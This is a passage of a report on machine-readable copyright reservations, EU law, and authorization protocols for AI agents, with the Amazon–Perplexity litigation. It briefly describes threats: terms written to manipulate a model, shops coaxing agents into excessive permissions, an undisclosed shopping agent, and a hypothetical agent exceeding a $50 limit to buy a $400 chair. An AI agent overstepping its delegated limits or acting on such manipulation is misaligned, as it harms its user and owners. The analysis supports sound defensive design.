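The term `ai-input` covers giving a page to a model so that it can answer a question, a use missing from the IETF draft. RSL treats a list of permitted uses as complete, so this licence also prohibits training. RSL's steering committee issued version 1.0 in December 2025 and calls it a "Recommendation", but the label gives it no standing at W3C or the IETF.

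News agencies sell content on more detailed terms. Their standards body, the IPTC, publishes RightsML. It began as a format called ACAP and became a set of terms for use with ODRL (*RightsML Version 1.0 Experimental Phase 1*, 2012). At the London workshop in July 2026, the IPTC reported that some agencies use RightsML, but that AP, Reuters and dpa handle rights through text written for people.

ODRL's community group is also working on terms for AI. W3C (2026) announced the first draft of its *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary* on 27 May, and the document is still labelled "very early draft". It adds actions such as `ai-train` and `ai-augment`, and its example policy allows training on a dataset only for research and development. The draft describes four existing vocabularies, including those of the IETF and RSL, as overlapping and incompatible. It lists equivalent terms in some of them so that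 programs can translate between them. W3C's (2026) minutes of a June meeting show that members still doubted whether "data mining" was the right top-level concept and wanted to add issues about what happens to data after an AI system has processed it.

In Hohfeld's terms, these formats do different things:

| Format | What an owner does by publishing it |
|---|---|
| robots.txt and the IETF preferences | Makes a request, which creates no legal relation by itself |
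| TDMRep | Exercises a power: the value 1 ends the privilege to mine that EU law would otherwise give |
| RSL | Makes an offer, which gives the reader a power to gain a privilege by accepting the terms |
| RightsML and the ODRL AI vocabulary | Grants privileges and imposes duties, with ODRL's gaps on powers |

None of the six lets Rosa, the passer-by in photo 17, state her own claim. RSL comes nearest, because it lets the archive warrant that it has obtained the consents needed for personal data. But a program cannot tell from the archive's warranty whether Rosa agreed.

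### Following one reservation

Suppose the archive publishes this TDMRep file, modelled on an example in the specification:

```
[
  { "location": "/photos/previews/*.jpg", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/photos/", "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "/policies/mining.json" },
  { "location": "/letters/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

A crawler that collects training data and wants the page `/photos/17.html` would go through these steps:

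1. Before it collects anything, it requests `/.well-known/tdmrep.json`, which is in the same place on every site that uses this method.
2. It compares the page's path with each rule in order and takes the first match. The rule for previews doesn't fit, so the rule for `/photos/` applies, and the archive has reserved its rights.
3. It fetches the page and checks the header that the server sends with it. A `tdm-reservation` value there would replace the one from the file. There is none, so the reservation stands.
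4. It checks the metadata inside the page, which would replace both earlier values. Again there is none.
5. It can then fetch the policy, an ODRL offer with the archive's contact details and a permission to mine. The permission carries a duty to obtain consent first.
6. Unless its operator gets that consent, it leaves the page out of the training data.

The order of the rules matters in step 2, because listing `/photos/` first would have reserved the archive's previews by mistake. The "duty" in step 5 is a condition for mining, an example of the double use of the word that Kebede and colleagues criticized.

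The same file may be unclear to an AI agent. If its user wants a short description of photo 17, the agent has to decide whether describing one photo is mining. TDMRep defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations", which fits a study of 10,000 photos better than a caption for one photo.

The formats also disagree on how to combine an owner's statements:

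| What the owner has published | TDMRep | IETF draft | RSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal for the whole site and a permission for one page | The page is open | The page is closed, unless the parties have another way to settle conflicts | The page is open |
| Nothing | No reservation | "Unknown", and the reader picks a default | No licence |

An owner who publishes the same wishes in two formats can therefore give a careful crawler two different answers.

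### What "machine-readable" requires

Lawmakers and standards bodies often call for machine-readable terms without defining the phrase. Vaughan, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, proposed a definition in an Internet-Draft, a working document for discussion at the IETF, in July 2026. The draft is an individual's proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It separates five properties:

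- **Parseable:** every program recovers the same structure from the file.
- **Interpretable:** each term has a published definition, so no program has to guess what it means.
- **Discoverable:** a program can find the terms if it knows only the address of the asset.
- **Actionable:** the terms give a definite answer about the action that the program is about to take.
- **Verifiable:** a program can establish that an authorised party wrote the terms and that nobody has changed them.

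A contract pasted into a JSON file fails at the start, because a program can parse the file but gets the contract as one long piece of prose. Programs can find and parse robots.txt, but they can't act on it when deciding about training. ODRL does best on interpretability, but leaves finding and authenticating a policy to other systems. TDMRep is clear because it covers only one narrow question, whether the owner reserves text and data mining rights.

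Almost every format in Vaughan's survey fails on verifiability. A robots.txt file shows only that whoever controls the website put it there, and that may not be the photographer whose pictures the site displays. If an intermediary removes a reservation of rights, a program has no way to detect that the owner made one. C2PA, a system for attaching signed records to media files, can reveal changes and identify the signer, but it doesn't establish that the signer had any rights in the picture.

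Vaughan warns crawler operators against using these gaps as an excuse. No existing format has all five properties, so an operator that demanded all of them could ignore every owner. An unsigned reservation still shows what the owner wants.

Vaughan also rules out having a language model read prose terms and decide what they allow. Models can misread the terms, nobody can check their answers without rereading the text, and an owner or third party could write terms that manipulate the model. These are good reasons for caution, although Common Crawl has an interest in the question because it runs one of the crawlers that would have to obey prose terms. Vaughan's argument from scale is weaker for AI agents. A crawler visits billions of pages and cannot read each site's contract, but an agent that uses five sources for a task can read the terms of all five. If it ignored prose, it would miss the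 terms of AP and Reuters altogether.

### When a reservation binds

A published preference creates a duty only if some law or contract gives it that effect. Keller and Thomson state that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and they leave the legal consequences to each jurisdiction. In Jones and Sergot's formula, publishing `train-ai=n` counts as a legally significant act only under some institution's rules.

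Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The law therefore gives these people a privilege to mine the work and gives the rightsholder a power to end it. After a reservation, a company needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine the work.

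Article 3 of the directive limits that power. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner has reserved the right, so they have an immunity. If a university's crawler reads `tdm-reservation: 1` on the archive's site, the university may still mine the photos for research, but a company may not. Since the file is the same for both, the program also needs information about whom it works for.

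A German case tested what form a reservation must take. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles datasets for training AI models. LAION argued that a restriction is machine-readable only if a program can find, understand and classify it without risk of error. *LAION Round 2*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary by an editor of the IETF vocabulary, reports that the appeal court in Hamburg required that programs be able to act on a reservation in practice. The court applied this test to the technology available at the time of the events, so the ruling does not settle whether terms in plain English would be enough now that language models can read them.

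The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, and the EU's AI Office enforces this. Companies that signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice have promised to use crawlers that respect robots.txt, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They have also promised to respect other formats on a list that the Commission was still preparing in July 2026. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission will review the list at least every two years. Until the list is published, an owner who uses only TDMRep or RSL cannot be sure that the signatories will check for that format.

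The Commission has also studied a central registry in which owners would register fingerprints of their works. A reservation on the archive's website doesn't help if somebody has copied photo 17 to another site. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found fingerprinting could identify works even after people share, reformat or rename them.

Most AI agents fetch pages to answer a question, and the EU's top court has yet to decide how copyright applies to that. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Gemini drew on its news articles. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles in real time may, in certain circumstances, infringe the publisher's rights.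 The process can involve several copies, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats some technical copies as freely allowed and others as legally relevant. It considers separately whether the chatbot's answer is itself a reproduction.

Outside the EU, these signals have no comparable effect by default. The owner's copyright applies with whatever exceptions national law contains, and American courts judge fair use case by case. Publishing a reservation there adds no duties beyond those copyright already imposes, and crawlers don't gain permission when an owner hasn't published one. RSL is meant to add duties through contract. Its specification treats a crawler that ignores the licence as breaking the site's terms of service, but a court would have to decide whether the crawler's operator ever agreed to those terms.

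### How many owners use them

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports a survey of about 500 news publishers. IPTC's program read each site's robots.txt and looked for other signals. The survey included publishers that had blocked the program, because dropping them would have removed the sites most likely to opt out.

About half of the publishers blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers in robots.txt, and a quarter blocked more than 20. Other formats were rare:

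| Signal | Publishers using it |
|---|---|
| A robots.txt block on at least one AI crawler | 250 of 509 |
| Content-Signal, an extension of robots.txt from the network company Cloudflare with separate values for training, AI answers and search | 21 of 502 |
| A TDMRep file | 9 |
| An RSL licence | 2 of 502 |

The counts for Content-Signal and RSL come from the IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* and *RSL — License*. The two publishers with RSL licences were Bild and The Guardian. The nine TDMRep files may not all be refusals, because the IPTC recorded only that each file existed and had not yet read the value inside.

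Large publishers block crawlers more often. Press Gazette reports that among 100 leading American and British news sites, 81% of the American sites and 77% of the British ones blocked training crawlers.

Publishers block AI agents less often than training crawlers. In the IPTC survey, 38% of sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 25% blocked ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when it fetches a page at a user's request. For Anthropic's equivalents, ClaudeBot and Claude-User, the figures were 38% and 18%. Some publishers may welcome visits made for a reader, and others may not know the newer names. Blocking by name also leaves gaps, since 14% of the sites that blocked GPTBot did not block ClaudeBot.

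### Checking whether anyone complies

These surveys count the requests that owners publish, and none measures how often crawlers or AI agents obey them. Site operators can partly measure this by comparing their logs, which record each visit and the name the visitor gave, with the rules in force that day. But a crawler that gives the name of an ordinary browser looks like a human reader, so the logs make compliance look better than it is.

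Logs also record only the download, not what a company does with the page afterward. A company may fetch the page in exactly the same way whether or not it respects `train-ai=n`. The Hungarian publisher ran into this problem. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, though he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them for live retrieval.

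An AI agent's behaviour is easier to test, because a researcher can control the whole task. The researcher could give an agent a job that it can finish quickly with a reserved page or more slowly with an open one, and count how often it uses the reserved page. The researcher would also need to run the task with no reservation on the page, since an agent might avoid the page for other reasons. The test would also need to record whether the agent read the terms, because an agent that never requests `tdmrep.json` needs better software, but better file formats will not stop an agent that reads the file and uses the page anyway.

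Owners in the EU have one outside source of information about training, a summary of training content that companies offering general-purpose models must publish. The summary names the companies' crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of the web domains they collected from. Small companies need list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A national newspaper may appear on such a list, but a small photo archive probably won't. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer owners' questions about particular domains.

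## Delegated authority: showing what an AI agent may do for its user

An owner's terms give a server only part of the information it needs. If the photo archive lets a customer's AI agent download 50 images, its server must still check that the program requesting an image works for that customer and that the customer wants the download. A stranger's program could give the customer's name, and the customer may have told the AI agent to fetch only ten images.

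In Hohfeld's terms, the customer exercises a power by authorizing the AI agent. The authorization makes some of the agent's acts count as the customer's, but the customer cannot give the agent more authority than the customer has. A customer with a licence for 50 images can authorize the agent to download at most 50, and no instruction from the customer removes the duty to Rosa.

### Three tokens

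South and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build on two protocols that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user allow one service to use an account at another, as when an online calendar reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. Programs present tokens, which are digital records that a service can verify, and the proposal uses three:

- **User ID token:** identifies the user. An identity provider such as Google issues it, as it does for ordinary logins.
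- **Agent-ID token:** identifies the AI agent, and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token:** authorizes that AI agent to act for that user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, sets limits and an expiry time, and can give an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

South and colleagues imagine a text-only AI agent that uses a physician's login to a medical portal. The portal gives it a video assessment that it cannot process, and it makes a diagnosis from the written notes alone. An agent-ID token could give the portal information about the agent's limitations, so that the portal could send the video to a person for review.

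The scheme has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can track which services the AI agent visits. W3C's verifiable credentials, signed claims that the holder presents directly, would give the provider less to track, but they lack OpenID Connect's well-tested support for renewing and revoking access.

### Turning an instruction into a policy

A user's limits may concern resources, such as which folders the AI agent can open, or tasks, such as drafting a report. South and colleagues think structured policy languages such as XACML and ODRL suit resources, which a program can list. They have three objections to relying on these languages alone:

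- Open-ended tasks are hard to describe as a set of operations.
- Policies become long and complex when there are many resources, or many possible actions on the web.
- A policy is often specific to one system, and somebody has to update it for the next.

The photo licence supports the first objection, because every encoding relied on somebody else to determine whether a use was "for research". The third objection is weaker against ODRL, whose terms can travel with an asset. But the dispute over "in the US" shows that two systems can share a term and still apply it differently.

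South and colleagues nevertheless want structured policies to do the enforcing, because they consider plain English too imprecise for security. Their method has three steps:

1. The user writes that the AI agent may read and write the directories about a project, but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into a policy, for example in XACML, that lists the project's directories and denies access to a folder called `financials2023`.
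3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

Most of the risk lies in the third step. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, and that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. A policy can also go out of date. If the firm adds a folder called `financials2024`, a ban that names only the 2023 folder does not cover it. South and colleagues did not test how accurately language models write such policies.

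### One request from user to shop

OAuth normally describes permissions with fixed labels called scopes, such as "read" or "write". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, argue that scopes don't suit an AI agent with a task such as finding and buying a laptop. Nobody knows in advance which comparisons, coupons and delivery options will come up, so a broad scope allows too much and a narrow one keeps interrupting the work. They let the AI agent propose a policy in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Three of these researchers had already proposed, in *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), that an AI agent submit a structured list of operations without the user's original words.

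Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine the Rego proposal with several others. Suppose a user wants an AI agent to put items under $50 into a cart at an online shop. The 15 steps in the framework come down to these:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider, and the AI agent receives an ID token addressed to the shop's authorization server, which issues access tokens.
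2. The AI agent sends that server the ID token, proof of its own identity and a proposed Rego policy.
3. The server checks both identities, and checks that the policy is valid Rego without dangerous operations such as fetching data from the web.
4. The server replies that it needs the user's consent, and the AI agent opens the server's consent page in the user's browser.
5. The page describes the operation in words, and the user confirms it.
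6. The server issues an access token that contains the policy and a signed record of the consent.
7. The AI agent presents the token with each request to the shop.
8. The shop checks the token, runs the policy on the request, and carries out the request or refuses it.

In simplified form, with the framework's example rule written out, the token contains:

```
{
  "sub": "user_12345",
  "act": { "sub": "wit://agent.example/..." },
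  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "rego_policy",
      "policy": "allow add_to_cart if amount <= 50" },
    { "type": "authorization_evidence",
      "displayed_content": "Add items under $50 to cart",
      "user_action": "confirmed_via_button_click" }
  ]
}
```

Here `sub` is the user's account at the shop and `act` identifies the AI agent. If the AI agent then tries to pay for the cart, the policy does not allow it. The shop can attach its requirements to the refusal, such as a maximum amount or a fresh confirmation by the user. The AI agent can request a wider policy, choose a more limited action or ask the user. A refusal with these requirements is more useful than a bare XACML refusal, but a malicious shop could use it to get an AI agent to request excessive permissions. Liu and colleagues therefore require the AI agent to check that it trusts the authorization server that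 the shop names.

The example also shows how a policy can differ from what the user agreed to. The user agreed to items "under $50", but the rule also allows an item that costs exactly $50. Neither version limits total spending. The IETF's *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026), a companion draft, describes the signed record as proof of the user's confirmation. The record can show what the user saw and clicked, but not that the policy has the same meaning as the text the user saw.

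Liu and colleagues treat the language model as untrusted and the software around it as trusted. If that software is malicious, it can propose a policy that looks strict but has a gap, like the Rego refund rule that ignored missing orders. The authorization server may not detect the gap, because their design lets it approve a request based on the accompanying list of actions and addresses, without analysing the Rego.

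The consent may also be out of date, because the sample token stays valid for about 13 and a half hours after the server issues it. If the user changes their mind in the first hour, a shop that checks only the signature and the expiry time will keep accepting requests.

### Passing the task to another AI agent

An AI agent may hand part of its task to another. OAuth tokens can already list the programs involved, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the list only identifies the programs and doesn't include the limits on each. In their scheme, the first AI agent signs a record of the handover and sends it to the authorization server with a policy for the second. The server checks the record and the policy, adds its own signature and issues a new token. The shop can then trace the second AI agent's authority back to the user's consent, much as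 XACML's delegation profile traces a policy back to a trusted one.

The server should also check that the second policy allows no more than the first, since nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they have. No algorithm can decide for every pair of Rego policies whether one is contained in the other, so Liu and colleagues let the server compare the lists of actions and addresses instead. This check alone would accept a second policy that raised the limit from $50 to $500, because the action and the address would be the same. Cedar policies would avoid the problem because a solver can compare them.

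Two rival proposals don't need the authorization server at each handover. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) aims to let any enforcement point verify offline that each token carries no more authority than the one before. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a program sign a new, narrower token for another program.

Offline handovers save time, but the owner may not learn about the second AI agent until it makes a request. That could matter to the photo archive, whose customer cannot license the images to others. If the second AI agent belongs to another company, handing it the download might itself break the licence, even though the token chain is valid.

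All of these drafts are proposals by individuals, not adopted standards. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and the current Rego draft expires on 11 December 2026.

### What the tokens leave out

The proposals cover the user's side of the authorization much better than the duties that come with it:

| Relation | What the tokens carry |
|---|---|
| The user's power to authorize the AI agent | A signed record that the user exercised it, with limits |
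| The user's privilege towards the service | A policy that the service's side has approved |
| The user's power to revoke | An expiry time, and in the 2025 proposal an address for checking revocation |
| The user's duties to the owner, such as deleting the images within 30 days | Nothing, because the policy only allows or refuses requests |
| Duties to third parties, such as Rosa | Nothing |
| The user's liability to be bound by what the AI agent does | Nothing |

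The last row matters when an AI agent exceeds its limits and the act still goes through. For example, an agent with a $50 limit might order a $400 chair through a browser where the user is logged in, so the shop never sees the limit. The agent was able to place the order but did not have the user's permission. Whether it had the power to bind the user depends on the law.

In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the doctrine of apparent authority may require a company to honour a deal made by a representative it never authorized, if the other side reasonably believed it had. South and colleagues note that nobody knows how courts will adapt this doctrine to AI agents. They expect verifiable tokens to reduce the need for it, since a shop could check an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. A shop that ignored a $50 limit in a token would then presumably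 have a weaker case for holding the user to a $400 order.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, may let a party avoid the consequences of an error that the other side would have caught by following an agreed security procedure. But a ruling held Air Canada responsible for information from its chatbot because it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's service.

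### When the user consents and the platform refuses

In the OAuth drafts, the service's side issues the token. A shop that doesn't want AI agents can therefore refuse to issue a token, even if the user has clearly consented. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns what happens if the AI agent accesses the shop anyway.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. The Assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Comet did not signal to Amazon when the Assistant was active. Such a signal would have let Amazon block it.

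Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a central question was whether the user's consent was enough authorization. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on an earlier case in which a company kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising.

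On 4 August an appeals court lifted the ban. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers:

| Perplexity | Amazon |
|---|---|
| Its servers never connect to Amazon's. Amazon's data goes to the user's computer first. | Its servers direct the Assistant, so the Assistant's acts are Perplexity's acts. |
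| The Assistant resembles a browser that fills in the user's address at checkout. | A browser displays pages passively, but the Assistant navigates the shop on its own. |
| Software has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. | Perplexity itself says that the Assistant behaves like "an efficient human shopper". |

The court held that the Assistant is a tool with which the user accesses Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the court resolved doubts in Perplexity's favour, and it worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. It also found little evidence of harm to Amazon.

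The court treated the AI agent's access as the customer's own, which leaves open what duties the customer owes Amazon. It did not decide that customers have a power to admit an agent against Amazon's wishes. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or on different facts. A delegation token would not have helped either side much, because it would have proved the user's permission, which the district judge had already accepted.

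Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court rejected its latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that an unauthorized AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse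 that the assistant cannot see passwords.

The message relies on a duty the customer owes Amazon, while the block stops the AI agent from shopping whether or not that duty exists. Neither determines whether an order is valid if an AI agent places it in breach of the terms.

### A proposed right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, published a month before the appeal ruling, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control this kind of account use. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the account's existing privileges. The user can revoke this authority. The proxy acts as the user's representative, not as a new account owner, and may do only what the user may do. The right covers only how the user exercises existing privileges, so it does not include a general right to scrape a site or get around its security.

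In Hohfeld's terms, this "right" has separate parts. The user's authority to appoint a proxy is a power. Protection from being shut out also requires a duty on the platform not to block the proxy, and perhaps an immunity from terms of service that forbid proxies.

Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model with a user, an AI agent provider and a platform. Each party first invests in the relationship, for example by adapting the AI agent to one shop. They then bargain over the gains, and each receives its Shapley value, the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

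Suppose, as an invented example, that cooperation among a user, a provider and a platform is worth $90. If the platform can veto the user's AI agent, no smaller group can earn anything, and each party gets $30. If the user and the provider could earn $60 without the platform, they would get $40 each and the platform $10. Now suppose the provider can make an improvement that raises the $90 to $99 and the $60 to $66. The provider would gain $3 under the veto and $4 without it, so it has less reason to invest when the platform has a veto.

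The model's results for the three arrangements are:

- **Platform control** leads users and providers to invest too little, because the platform can exclude them after they have spent the money.
- **User control** reduces that problem, but providers invest too little in safety, since other people bear some of the harm.
- **Certified delegation** protects an AI agent only if it meets a verifiable standard on matters such as authorization, revocability, records and data use. The platform may still refuse any other AI agent.

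No arrangement is best everywhere. User control works better where most of the value comes from the user's and the provider's own work, while platform control works better where privacy, identity or the stability of the system matters most. Zhang and Xu's simulations show that certification can reduce the losses that arise under either. But the simulations use assumed values, not estimates from an actual dispute, so we cannot tell from them which arrangement would suit Amazon's shop.
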